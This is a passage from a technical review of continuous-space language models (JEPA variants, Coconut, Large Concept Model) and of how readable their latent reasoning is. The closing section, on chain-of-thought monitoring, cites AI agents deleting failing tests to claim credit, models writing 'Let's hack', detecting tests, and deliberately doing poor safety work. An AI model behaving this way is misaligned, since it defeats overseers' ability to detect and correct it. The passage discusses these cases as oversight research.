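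A JEPA has an additional way to fail because it also learns its targets. If "cake" and "keys" are equally likely and have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best prediction is (0.5, 0.5), and the penalty is 0.5 whichever word is correct. If the encoder moves the two words to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the penalty drops to 0.02. The encoder can lower its penalty by giving different words similar vectors, which leads toward collapse. Base-LCM couldn't lower its penalty this way because SONAR's encoder was frozen.

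To test the argument, Dinh and Vo built T-JEPA, which hides short stretches of text and predicts only their vectors. They compared it with BERT, a standard model that learns to predict hidden words, after training both on the same three million sentences. T-JEPA did no better than guessing on two tests. It scored 50.0% on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where BERT scored 81.9%, and 33.3% on a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, where BERT scored 59.7%.

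The failure is clear, but its proposed cause is less certain. Dinh and Vo report that T-JEPA's predictions stopped improving before its vectors collapsed, which would mean that ambiguity caused the collapse. In five repeat runs, however, the vectors for different sentences pointed in nearly the same direction almost throughout training, so those runs can't show which problem came first.

Ambiguity evidently makes it harder, but not impossible, to learn from text by predicting internal vectors. Data2vec, a method from 2022, predicts a network's internal vectors for hidden parts of its input without predicting tokens, and *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* reports competitive results for it on language, speech and images.

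LLM-JEPA avoids most of the problem. It predicts the embedding of a complete second text, which the first text largely determines, and the next-token loss still lets the model divide its probability among several words. Dinh and Vo accept this explanation and also cite DLLM-JEPA (2026), which adds an embedding term to a language model that fills in masked tokens. It creates its two views by masking the same text differently, so it doesn't need paired texts. On GSM8K, it raised an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 39.5% to 44.9%, and from 42.6% to 61.3% when the prompt included four worked examples.

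### Semantic Tube Prediction: one text is enough

Huang and colleagues removed the need for pairs in February 2026. As a model processes a text, its final hidden state changes from one token to the next, tracing a path through latent space. They hypothesize that the path of an error-free model is nearly straight over short stretches, and they penalize departures from a straight line. At each training step, the program picks three random positions in the text, with hidden states h₁, h₂ and h₃ in that order:

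penalty = next-token loss + λ × (1 − cosine similarity of h₂ − h₁ and h₃ − h₂)

If the states are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the path is straight and the second term is zero. If the third state is (1, 1) instead, the path turns by 90 degrees and the term is λ × 1. Ordinary training already computes these hidden states, so the method needs no second pass and adds almost no computation. It also has no separate target encoder or trained predictor, which makes it closer to a rule about the shape of the path than to the original JEPA.

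The evidence for the hypothesis itself is weak. After ordinary fine-tuning, the quantity that λ multiplies was about 1.4. Three unrelated points in a high-dimensional space would give about 1.5, so the paths of ordinary models are far from straight. With λ at 0.08, the quantity fell to 0.6, which still corresponds to a turn of about 66 degrees. The penalty may help for a simpler reason, such as making the hidden states less erratic.

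It does help on NL-RX-SYNTH. Llama 1B matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning with a sixteenth of the training examples. It also learned both of the equivalent endings better than the other methods did:

| Reference expression ends in | Next-token loss only | LLM-JEPA | Semantic Tube Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.*` | 29.9% | 68.9% | 88.5% |
| `.*.*` | 28.0% | 32.0% | 68.0% |

The first ending is 35 times as common in the training data, and LLM-JEPA mostly learned that one. Huang and colleagues regard the ability to learn both as a sign that their method preserves diversity, although in this dataset the choice of ending doesn't affect what the expressions match.

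The method saves data but not computation, because the model went through the smaller dataset 16 times as often. Huang and colleagues say that the result violates the data term of the Chinchilla scaling laws, but those laws describe how pretraining loss falls with more data, and this experiment measured exact matches after fine-tuning on one narrow task. Huang and colleagues also report better accuracy than LLM-JEPA on five other datasets, but all of these experiments are fine-tuning. Since the method can be applied to any text, the most important remaining test is pretraining on ordinary text.

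### ER-JEPA: going back over earlier examples

Pu and colleagues, at Xi'an Jiaotong University, noticed that LLM-JEPA still makes mistakes when the predicted and actual embeddings are almost identical, and that as training continues, it gets some questions wrong that it had earlier answered correctly. Their method, ER-JEPA, stores training pairs in a memory that is needed only during training. At each step, it retrieves some of these pairs and applies both parts of the LLM-JEPA penalty to them again, as well as to the new examples.

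On NL-RX-SYNTH, with equal training computation, Llama 1B scored 53.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 68.8% with LLM-JEPA and 83.7% with ER-JEPA. The average results on the other four datasets also favored ER-JEPA. But a control experiment that applied the additional penalty to the current examples instead of stored ones reached 81.2%, so most of the improvement over LLM-JEPA doesn't depend on storing earlier examples. How the stored examples were chosen also made little difference, since choosing them at random gave 85.0%, slightly more than choosing ones related to the current batch.

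ER-JEPA made more correct predictions than LLM-JEPA, although its embeddings of the two views matched slightly less closely. A close match is evidently not enough to produce the right answer. ER-JEPA still needs paired views, and all these results come from one model with a billion parameters.

### VL-JEPA: from images to text embeddings

Captioned images provide an enormous number of paired views. *VL-JEPA* (2025), which LeCun co-authored, uses them to train a model that takes visual input and predicts the embedding of a text, such as the answer to a question about a picture. A separate decoder turns the embedding into words only when someone needs text.

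An ordinary vision-language model learns to produce the exact tokens of a reference answer. "Asleep on the sofa" and "napping on the couch" share few words, so the next-token loss treats them as largely different, while a good text encoder gives them similar vectors. This is one reason to expect a model that predicts vectors to learn efficiently, and *VL-JEPA* reports that its model does so more efficiently than models trained to generate text. The model also handles the noisy image–text pairs found on the web.

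The objection about alternative wordings is weaker here, because a picture and a specific question often leave only one plausible answer. If the encoder places different phrasings of that answer close together, their average is still a sensible target. The problem would return with an open-ended request, such as asking for a story about the picture.

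## How does this work relate to Meta's world-model research?

LeCun proposed JEPA as part of a design for a machine that plans by predicting the results of its actions. The Large Concept Model and LLM-JEPA share that design's emphasis on predicting representations. But like Coconut and the Byte Latent Transformer, they don't take actions as input or search for good ones. Judging by their authors and later history, the four also seem to be separate projects more than a single program.

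### What LeCun asked of a world model

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, learn to reason and plan, and represent what they perceive and intend to do at several levels of abstraction. He proposed a machine built around a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop.

The world model works like a JEPA, predicting in a learned representation space, but it also takes a possible action as input. To plan, the machine tries different actions in the model, scores each predicted outcome with a cost function, and chooses the actions with the lowest cost.

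Suppose a robot has to move a cup to the place shown in a photograph, and the encoder turns the photograph into the vector (2, 1). The world model predicts a vector for each action the robot might take, and the cost is the squared distance to the goal:

| Possible action | Predicted vector | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Push the cup right | (1.8, 0.9) | 0.05 |
| Lift the cup | (0.2, 1.0) | 3.24 |
| Push the cup left | (−1.0, 0.5) | 9.25 |

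The robot pushes the cup right, looks at the result and plans again. For longer tasks, it would compare whole sequences of actions.

FAIR came close to this with V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. Its researchers first trained an encoder on video, then froze it and trained a predictor on recordings of a robot arm, with the arm's movements as an additional input. The robot then searched for the movements whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal.

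### Four tests

The language models differ from this design in several ways:

| Model | What it learns to predict | Representation | Takes actions as input | Plans by explicit search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's proposal | The representation of the next state | Learned | Yes | Yes |
| V-JEPA 2, robot version | The representation of the next video frames | Learned from video, then frozen | Yes | Yes |
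| Large Concept Model | The SONAR vector of the next sentence | Learned from translation, then frozen | No | No |
| Coconut | The remaining written steps and the answer | Learned | No | No |
| Byte Latent Transformer | The next byte | Learned | No | No |
| LLM-JEPA | The next token, and the embedding of a second version of the text | Learned | No | No |

Of the four language models, the Large Concept Model is closest to Meta's world models in what it predicts, because it is the only one whose main task is to predict a representation of what comes next. LLM-JEPA also predicts a representation, but of the same content in another form. For example, it predicts the representation of a regular expression from its English description.

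Coconut passes representations from one step to the next but isn't trained to predict them, because its training loss covers only the text that follows the thoughts. The Byte Latent Transformer is the furthest from LeCun's proposal because it learns by predicting the raw data, which a JEPA is meant to avoid.

The Large Concept Model and the robot version of V-JEPA 2, a world model, both have frozen encoders, so the way each encoder learned is a more important difference. V-JEPA 2's encoder learned by predicting missing parts of videos, which encourages it to represent what is predictable about a scene. The Large Concept Model's encoder, SONAR, learned to translate single sentences, so nothing in its training encouraged it to make the next sentence easier to predict.

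None of the four language models has a separate input for actions. Barrault and colleagues describe a concept as "a higher level idea or action in a flow", but they mean that a sentence can describe an action. Their model processes "She opened the door" and "The door was heavy" in the same way. One could regard each sentence a model writes as an action and the reader's reply as its outcome. A system could then propose several offers in a negotiation, predict the reply to each and choose the offer with the best predicted reply. Developers could build such a system just as well around an ordinary token model, so it wouldn't be an advantage of the continuous-space models.

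Explicit search is also missing. In the Large Concept Model's planning experiment, the model generates one vector as a plan for the next paragraph and follows it without comparing it with other plans. Coconut is a less clear case, because Hao and colleagues believe that it explores several paths at once and drops the bad ones using "implicit value functions", internal estimates of how promising each path is. Even if that is right, which later studies dispute for GPT-2, Coconut would be searching through statements given in the question rather than predicting the results of different actions.

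### What the researchers wrote about LeCun's proposal

Barrault and colleagues write that their architecture resembles JEPA "to some extent", because both predict the representation of the next observation. But they say JEPA puts more emphasis on learning the representation space, while their model focuses on "accurate prediction in the existing embedding space".

The same paper later cites JEPA models for images and video and says that nobody had yet explored equivalent models for language. The Large Concept Model evidently didn't count as one. LLM-JEPA, which appeared nine months later, is closer to a JEPA for language, although it still depends on next-token prediction.

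Hao and colleagues cite LeCun for a different point. They argue that a model that writes its chain of thought one token at a time will struggle to imitate human reasoning on complex problems, which typically require planning and search. They share this criticism of ordinary language models with LeCun, but they don't add a world model or cost function as he proposes. They emphasize that the search-like behavior appeared without any training for it.

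### One shift, or several projects?

There is a good case that Meta's language and world-model research are part of a single change of direction. Barrault and colleagues complain that language models lack "explicit reasoning and planning at multiple levels of abstraction", nearly the same wording as LeCun's question about levels of abstraction. LeCun's proposal also includes a hierarchical JEPA, whose upper levels predict further ahead in less detail. The Large Concept Model looks like a first attempt at the same structure for text, with sentences above words and paragraph plans above sentences.

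Both designs also face the averaging problem when a situation can develop in several ways. LeCun proposes giving the predictor an additional variable whose values lead to different outcomes. The Large Concept Model's diffusion process uses its random starting vector in a similar way.

When FAIR published three of these projects in December 2024, it said its goal was "advanced machine intelligence", a name LeCun also used for a personal research program and later for a company. The projects can be read as trying out parts of one idea, that a model should do its important work on representations and produce words or pixels only when someone needs them. It would make sense for early experiments to leave out actions and search, since a model has to predict well before it can plan well.

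The case for separate projects begins with who did the work. The papers on the Large Concept Model and Coconut have no author in common. LeCun is an author of LLM-JEPA but not of the other three. Instead, the names connect each project with earlier work on the same kind of problem:

- Duquenne and Schwenk worked on SONAR, the Large Concept Model and V-LCM, and Janeiro on the Large Concept Model and OmniSONAR. This line of work comes from translation.
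- Sukhbaatar and Su worked on both Dualformer and Coconut, and Sukhbaatar on Searchformer too. This line comes from teaching transformers to search and reason.
- Pagnoni worked on the Byte Latent Transformer and on the later studies of patch length and faster generation, which concern the architecture of language models.

The teams had some contact with each other. For example, Jason Weston co-wrote both the Coconut and Byte Latent Transformer papers, and Barrault and colleagues thank Luke Zettlemoyer, who also co-wrote the Byte Latent Transformer paper, for comments.

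The earlier research they build on also differs. Barrault and colleagues compare their model with systems that choose or fill in whole sentences and with diffusion models for text. They base their planning experiment on a 1977 linguistic theory that every text has an overall structure, and on research into writing from outlines. Hao and colleagues took their training method from implicit chain of thought. They mention the Large Concept Model only in a list of other architectures for latent reasoning, and say Coconut differs from these because it focuses on general multi-step reasoning.

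The second reading has better support. A shared research program would probably have produced some shared components or tests, but Coconut doesn't use SONAR, the Large Concept Model has no continuous thoughts, and neither team tested its model on choosing actions. The Large Concept Model does use an idea from JEPA, and LLM-JEPA draws on JEPA more heavily. For Coconut and the Byte Latent Transformer, almost the only connection to world-model research is that researchers in both areas are dissatisfied with tokens.

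### Meta's reorganizations

FAIR's position within Meta changed several times after these projects appeared. Joelle Pineau, who led the lab, left in May 2025, according to The Verge. By early July, Meta had combined FAIR with the team behind its Llama models and several infrastructure groups to form Meta Superintelligence Labs, AIwire (2025) reported. Alexandr Wang, Meta's new chief AI officer, led the new organization.

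In August 2025, Wang divided the organization into four groups. TBD Lab would train the large models, two groups would handle products and infrastructure, and FAIR would continue longer-term research (Kalley Huang, *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*). The researchers who had developed the continuous-space methods were therefore in a different group from the people who trained Meta's main language models.

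Roth reported in *Meta is axing 600 roles across its AI division* that Meta then cut about 600 jobs from the division in October 2025, including some at FAIR. Storyboard18 reported that the cuts fell disproportionately on FAIR. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, now reported to Wang. Many observers took these changes as a sign that FAIR had lost influence.

SiliconANGLE's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025) reported LeCun's departure on November 19, 2025. LeCun had spent five years as FAIR's founding director and seven as Meta's chief AI scientist, and planned to stay until the end of the year. Rosario's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* reported that Meta would remain a partner of the new company.

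That company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, aims to build world models that understand physics and have a lasting memory. Smith (2025) reported that it was in talks with investors in December 2025 at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. The following June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) put its funding at $1.03 billion. LeCun became its executive chairman. He considers large language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

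Pascale Fung, whom Barrault and colleagues thank for comments in the Large Concept Model paper, was also working at AMI Labs by July 2026. In Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* (2026), Fung argued that JEPA has a structural advantage over world models that generate raw data.

In spring 2026, Meta cut about 8,000 more jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees to different work. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) also describes a major reorganization of the company's AI research. FAIR survived, and in June 2026 it was gaining staff from Virtue AI, a security company. Virtue AI co-founder Sanmi Koyejo was to report to FAIR's head, according to Axios.

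FAIR's work on sentence vectors continued after LeCun left, with OmniSONAR and Spectrum. This is further evidence that the work didn't depend on his world-model program, although researchers may have been finishing projects they had begun before he left.

### Are the methods in Meta's released models?

According to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026), Wang was still chief AI officer in October 2026. Meta's main models were by then called Muse, and that month the company released the weights of a version with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions none of the four methods. A short announcement leaves out most of a model's design, so this alone is weak evidence that Meta didn't use them.

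Two details in the announcement indicate that Muse Spark Open very probably generates text in the ordinary way. Meta gives the model's input length in tokens (one million), which would be an odd unit for a model that works on sentences or byte patches. The model also runs on common programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp, which are built to feed a language model one chosen token after another. A model that fed its hidden states back as input, as Coconut does, would normally need changes to those programs.

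The same reasoning can't rule out a method that changes only training. A model trained with an extra loss term like LLM-JEPA's has the same architecture as one trained without it and runs on the same software, so only Meta's account of the training could settle whether Meta used such a term.

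## Can people read the intermediate steps of these models?

A model that reasons in tokens, as Muse Spark Open very probably does, produces text that anyone can read. Coconut instead produces six vectors, and the Large Concept Model produces one for each sentence. Researchers can turn many of these vectors back into text. In small models doing grade-school arithmetic, that text often matches the expected solution, but there is much less evidence that it explains the model's answer.

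### Legibility, accuracy and faithfulness

Suppose a program reads one of Coconut's continuous thoughts from Carmen's problem about crosswords and sudokus, and prints "30". This leaves three things to find out:

- Legibility: can a person recover anything meaningful from the vector? The 30 suggests so, because Carmen's crosswords take 30 minutes.
- Accuracy: does the vector really contain that number, or did the program fill a gap with a likely one?
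- Faithfulness: did the model use the 30 to get to 70, or did it reach 70 some other way?

When a model reasons in writing, people can read its steps accurately because each token they see is the one the model receives as its next input. The text may still not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models wrote invalid searches and still found correct paths, and Aswal and colleagues cite studies in which written explanations misrepresented a model's reasons. Reasoning in vectors has the same problem, and translating the vectors into text can introduce further errors.

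### The Large Concept Model: readable sentences, unreadable steps between them

SONAR's decoder can turn every sentence vector the Large Concept Model predicts into a sentence, so people can read these vectors by design. But Two-Tower runs its denoiser 40 times to predict one sentence, and people can't read that computation because nobody has trained a decoder for the vectors inside its layers. One could give SONAR's decoder a half-denoised vector, but early in the process the model's best prediction is an average of several possible sentences. The decoder would probably still produce fluent text, but it might not match any of those sentences.

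A finished sentence can mislead too, especially if it contains a number. Suppose the model is writing a manual and predicts a vector very close to that of "Open the valve when the pressure reaches 150 bar." Numbers are among the most fragile things in SONAR's space, so the decoder might print "115 bar". The printed sentence is grammatical and plausible, so a reader has no reason to suspect an error. But the model continues from the vector, not the printed text. If its next sentence is "At 140 bar, the valve is still closed", the reader will think the model has contradicted itself, although only the decoding was wrong.

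The opposite error is harder to notice. The vector might lie between the vectors of several sentences that give different pressures, and the decoder would still have to print one figure. The reader would then see a precise figure that the vector did not specify.

Developers could avoid this mismatch by re-encoding each printed sentence and having the model continue from the new vector. The reader and the model would then work from the same text, but this would take extra computation and lose anything the original vector held beyond the sentence. It would make the printed text accurate but wouldn't ensure that it was faithful. Barrault and colleagues didn't test the model on problems with several steps, so it isn't known whether its earlier sentences help it reach a later conclusion.

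### Reading a continuous thought through the output layer

Coconut has no decoder for its thoughts. When it writes words, it uses a matrix W to turn each final hidden state into token probabilities. Researchers can also apply W to a thought and list the most probable tokens, a method called vocabulary projection or the logit lens. Hao and colleagues note that the model never does this calculation in latent mode, because they don't intend the thoughts to map back to language. When they tried it on arithmetic problems, the tokens listed for the first thought often included possible intermediate results.

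Dilgren and Wiegreffe show the full readout for Carmen's problem, whose written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. These are some of the highest-ranked tokens at each point in a GPT-2 Coconut model:

| Hidden state | Highest-ranked tokens |
|---|---|
| Thought 1 | A marker that precedes answers, 3, 10 |
| Thought 2 | 30, −20, 20 |
| Thought 3 | An end-of-text marker, "whereas" |
| Thought 4 | The answer marker, 5, 8 |
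| Thought 5 | 40, 7.0, 44 |
| Thought 6 | The answer marker, 30, the end-of-text marker |
| State after thought 6 | 70, 74 |

Someone who knows the solution can easily find it here. The inputs to each multiplication appear first, and the product appears in the next thought. But the list also contains −20, 44 and "whereas", which a reader has to decide to ignore, and it has no multiplication sign. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the thoughts rarely encode operators in a form that vocabulary projection can pick up.

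Coconut's training doesn't require the thoughts to be even this readable, since the loss covers only the text after them. The second thought could project to "whereas" instead of 30 without increasing the loss, as long as it was just as useful for predicting that text. Hao and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage because the model might find a better representation than language.

The thoughts are probably readable because the model learned to write out the equations before it had any continuous thoughts, and its final hidden states had to predict the numbers in them. GPT-2 also uses one table for both its embeddings and W, so a thought that projects to 30 resembles the ordinary embedding of 30 when it comes back as an input. The model can therefore keep using what it has learned about that token. A model trained differently might not produce thoughts so close to words.

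### How many of the thoughts the models needed

A readable thought explains little if the model would have given the same answer without it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore began by cutting the reasoning short. They trained Coconut and CODI models from GPT-2 and from Llama 3.2 1B, each with six thoughts, and inserted the closing marker after anywhere from zero to five of them. They then recorded how much of the reasoning a model needed before its answer stopped changing. For models that write their steps, they removed whole steps. These are the averages:

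| Model | GSM8k (arithmetic) | ProsQA (logic) | ProntoQA (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, written reasoning | 99.3% | 97.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 69.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 53.6% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 1B, written reasoning | 90.6% | 74.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 1B, Coconut | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 1B, CODI | 37.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that on the logic tests, the latent models had almost always reached their answer before the first thought, so interpreting those thoughts can't explain the answer. On arithmetic, GPT-2 Coconut needed about four of its six thoughts, but the Llama version needed fewer than two. Results were similar in their test with average thoughts on GSM8k, where the Llama Coconut model lost 5.8 percentage points and the two CODI models lost 25.0 and 31.5. They looked for readable reasoning only on GSM8k, where the thoughts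 made a difference.

### Searching for a known solution

To check more than a handful of examples, the researchers wrote a program that works backwards from the answer. For Carmen's problem, it searches the top ten tokens of the thoughts for 30 and 40, then searches earlier points for the inputs to each multiplication. A solution counts as found only if every part appears in an order the calculation could follow. They ran the program on 1,194 test problems, most of which had several valid solutions.

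In GPT-2 Coconut, the program found the original solution for 54% of the problems the model got right. Accepting any of the listed solutions raised this to 65%, and letting the program take inputs directly from the question raised it to 93%. The other three models mostly store results without the inputs. The program found a solution for 65% to 71% of their correct answers when it could use numbers from the question, and for 8% to 17% when it could not.

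With ten tokens listed per thought, some matches could occur by chance, so the researchers also searched the lists for solutions to unrelated problems of the same length. Even the best of five such solutions appeared only 2% to 8% of the time. The original matches are therefore evidence that the vectors contain the expected intermediate results.

When the answer was wrong, the program still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. In one problem, Bailey gets an allowance of $5 a week for eight weeks and ends up with $100, so the starting amount was 100 − 40 = $60. The Coconut model answered 140. Both 40 and 60 were in its lists, but 140 ranked higher, apparently because the model had added the 40 instead of subtracting it. A search for only the correct solution would therefore find it in this run, even though the model didn't follow it.

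Longer solutions were harder to find. The rate for GPT-2 Coconut fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems, and the rate for GPT-2 CODI fell from 85% to 20%. The search program caused some of the misses. In a problem about crabs, the model combined two additions into 36 + 46 + 40 = 122, which is valid but wasn't among the listed solutions. In another problem, the readout gave 30% as 30, while the listed solution had 30/100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore treat their rates as lower bounds.

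### Finding a solution nobody has supplied

A person monitoring a model usually won't have the correct solution to compare with, especially when the model is wrong. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, doesn't require one. It takes the highest-ranked whole number in a thought as the result of a step and tries every combination of available numbers and arithmetic operators that could produce it. It then tests these candidates by changing the question.

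In one example, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. A thought in the Llama CODI model reads 17, which could be 22 − 5 or, less sensibly, 5 + 22 − 10. The two candidates make different predictions when a number in the question changes:

| Change to the question | 5 + 22 − 10 would become | 22 − 5 would become | New readout |
|---|---|---|---|
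| 22 to 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 22 to 21 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 to 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 to 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

The method gives each candidate three tests. The odd one passed one of its tests, and 22 − 5 passed all three of its tests. The program then found 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, and worked back from the answer to join the steps into a complete solution.

For GPT-2 Coconut, the method found and verified a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one test, 84% when each had to pass two, and 67% when each had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. So when the method can't verify a complete solution, that is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong, possibly because the model skipped a step.

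The tests are good evidence of accuracy, since the readout changes as the equation predicts, but they don't establish faithfulness. The model might compute 17 but get 390 another way, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe say they haven't shown that the model uses the steps they found. The method is also limited to problems that have a short list of possible operators and numbers that are each a single token and easy to tell apart. Only 460 of the test problems qualified. The method would be hard to use on logic problems, where many steps have the same result, "true" or "false".

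Aswal and colleagues compared the readouts of several GPT-2 models with the written solutions. A model with pause tokens, which feeds no hidden states back, matched more intermediate results overall than CODI did. The pause-token model may be doing real arithmetic at those positions, so its readouts aren't necessarily false, but finding an intermediate result in a thought isn't evidence that feeding the thought back matters. In every model, the readouts matched the order of the written steps much less well as the solutions went on.

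Conversely, part of a thought can affect the answer even when people can't interpret it. When Aswal and colleagues removed the directions within a thought to which the answer was most sensitive, arithmetic accuracy dropped in every model they tested. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. They don't know what the sensitive directions mean.

### Changing the numbers inside CODI

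The best evidence of faithfulness comes from an experiment that changed the vectors themselves. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues ran it on a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B and described it in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. They used 1,000 problems made from 20 templates, and each problem had two intermediate results. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then each member recruits 2 more, so the steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24.

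Vocabulary projection gave 8 at the third thought and 16 at the fifth. Most of the other tokens had very low probabilities and made little sense. The intermediate results were just as visible in problems the model got wrong, so seeing them didn't show whether the model used them.

Cywinski and colleagues then replaced the third or fifth thought with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy didn't change if those problems had the same intermediate results, but it dropped noticeably if they had different ones. Replacing the other thoughts in this way had no effect, and even random vectors in the last two positions didn't lower accuracy.

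The researchers also predicted specific wrong answers. If the replacement for the fifth thought in the team problem came from problems where the second result was 20, a model that relied on that thought should answer 8 + 20 = 28. The predicted answers came up much more often than with a random replacement or none at all, but still not very often. The model still had the original question, whose correct answer hadn't changed.

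To test how much the thoughts can do alone, the researchers blurred the numbers in the question by averaging over 50 versions of each problem. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Thoughts from other problems with the same two intermediate results worked equally well, so those results were evidently the useful content. For these problems, "it worked out 8, then 16" is a true but incomplete explanation, because the model also does part of the calculation while it processes the question.

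It is less clear whether the thoughts improve CODI's accuracy. Like Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Cywinski and colleagues trained a single model to answer in three ways. On GSM8k it scored 36.7% with direct answers, 42.1% with written reasoning and 41.6% with continuous thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Llama 1B version did slightly worse with continuous thoughts (33.7%) than with direct answers (36.1%).

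### Training a second model to describe the thoughts

Vocabulary projection gives only single tokens, so it would be a poor way to read a thought such as "the customer is probably lying". A second language model might describe such a thought in a sentence. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains models to do this for ordinary hidden states. The oracle's prompt contains the hidden-state vectors in place of some blank tokens, along with a question in plain language. In one test, the oracle has to recover a secret word from a model trained to hide it.

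An oracle has to learn from examples with known answers, but nobody knows the right description of a continuous thought. iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describes this problem with a CODI model. The oracle was trained on three substitute tasks: estimating how much removing a step would affect the answer, predicting the answer early, and guessing the question from the thoughts and the answer. Its descriptions were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, it replied 72, the final answer. All three training tasks involved the final answer, so the oracle had probably learned to find little besides that. These are quick, informal notes on a single attempt, but they illustrate that a readable description can be inaccurate.

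An oracle can also leave out something that the hidden state represents. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what a hidden state represents and what the oracle can put into words, and reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

Other researchers make describing the steps part of the model's training. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026), one component produces a series of vectors, and a separate decoder turns each vector into up to eight tokens of reasoning. The decoder's tokens are never fed back into the first component. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026), which deals with questions about images, feeds hidden states back as Coconut does but adds a loss for producing the written reasoning from them. Chang and colleagues keep the decoder for their codes separate from the language model so that it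 doesn't disturb the model's own representations.

Unlike Coconut's training, these methods encourage the model to form readable thoughts. But as with the codes in *Token Assorted*, the decoder may print a standard solution even when the model took a shortcut. The information that determines the answer could also be in a part of the vector that the decoder does not use. A fair test would be to change a thought and check whether the description and the answer change together, much as Cywinski and colleagues did with CODI's numbers.

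### CoCoMix: features with names

CoCoMix learns to predict another model's features during pretraining. People name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, such as texts with website addresses, and can then look up which features CoCoMix predicts at each token. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* presents this as a way to inspect and steer the model. The predicted features can also affect the output, because the later layers receive a vector made from them.

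A feature's name leaves out a lot, though. A reader who sees "website address" can't tell which address is meant or why it matters. The features come from GPT-2, so they show what a smaller model would have represented at that point, which may differ from what the new model is computing. The ordinary hidden states carry everything else. Even an accurate name may therefore explain little about the next word, but CoCoMix writes any reasoning in ordinary tokens, so its users can still read everything they could before.

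### How the designs compare

| Design | What a person can read | Evidence that it affects the answer | Largest model tested | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Concept Model | Whole sentences, but not the steps between them | Not tested on multi-step problems | 7 billion parameters | Summaries and stories |
| Coconut | Mostly numbers, without operators | Removing thoughts hurts arithmetic but not logic | 1 billion for readability, 4 billion for causal tests | Grade-school arithmetic, artificial logic, common sense |
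| CODI | Intermediate results | Changing a stored number sometimes changes the answer as predicted | 1 billion for readability, 4 billion for causal tests | The same |
| CoCoMix | Names of features | Later layers use the features by design | 1.4 billion | Text prediction, common sense, science |

The causal tests by Li and colleagues included four-billion-parameter models and common-sense questions. Nobody in these studies has read the intermediate steps of a model doing open-ended work such as programming or planning a project.

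Dilgren and Wiegreffe, as well as Cywinski and colleagues, suspect that the models they studied are readable partly because those models were trained on written solutions. Teaching a model to use continuous thoughts in pretraining, or by reinforcement learning alone, would do less to keep those thoughts close to words. Larger models may also be harder to read. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe switched from GPT-2 to Llama 1B, the share of verified solutions fell by up to 49 percentage points for Coconut but changed by no more than eight for CODI, which is trained to produce written reasoning throughout.

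## What would be lost if leading AI systems stopped reasoning in words?

Leading AI systems still write out much of their reasoning before they answer or act. Their developers read it, mostly with the help of other models, to find errors and signs of bad intentions. If these systems switched to continuous thoughts, people could still see what the systems did but would have much less evidence of why. That evidence is already incomplete, and it got weaker in 2026 even though no leading developer announced such a switch.

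### What developers learn from the text

Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a bug and deletes the failing test instead. It may have misunderstood the task, or it may be trying to get credit for work it hasn't done. The code looks the same in both cases, but a written line of reasoning such as "the test still fails, so I'll remove it" would show which explanation is right.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cites misbehaving models that wrote "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" in their reasoning. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious cases. The developer can then block the action or investigate it. Reading the reasoning also helps researchers notice faulty tests, for example when a model has memorized the answers or detects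 that it is being tested.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. The advantage depends on the kind of misbehavior. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, highly destructive behavior is usually evident from the actions alone. But if a model deliberately does poor work on safety research, its actions look much like an honest failure, so this is where losing the written reasoning would hurt developers most.

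### The 2025 position paper

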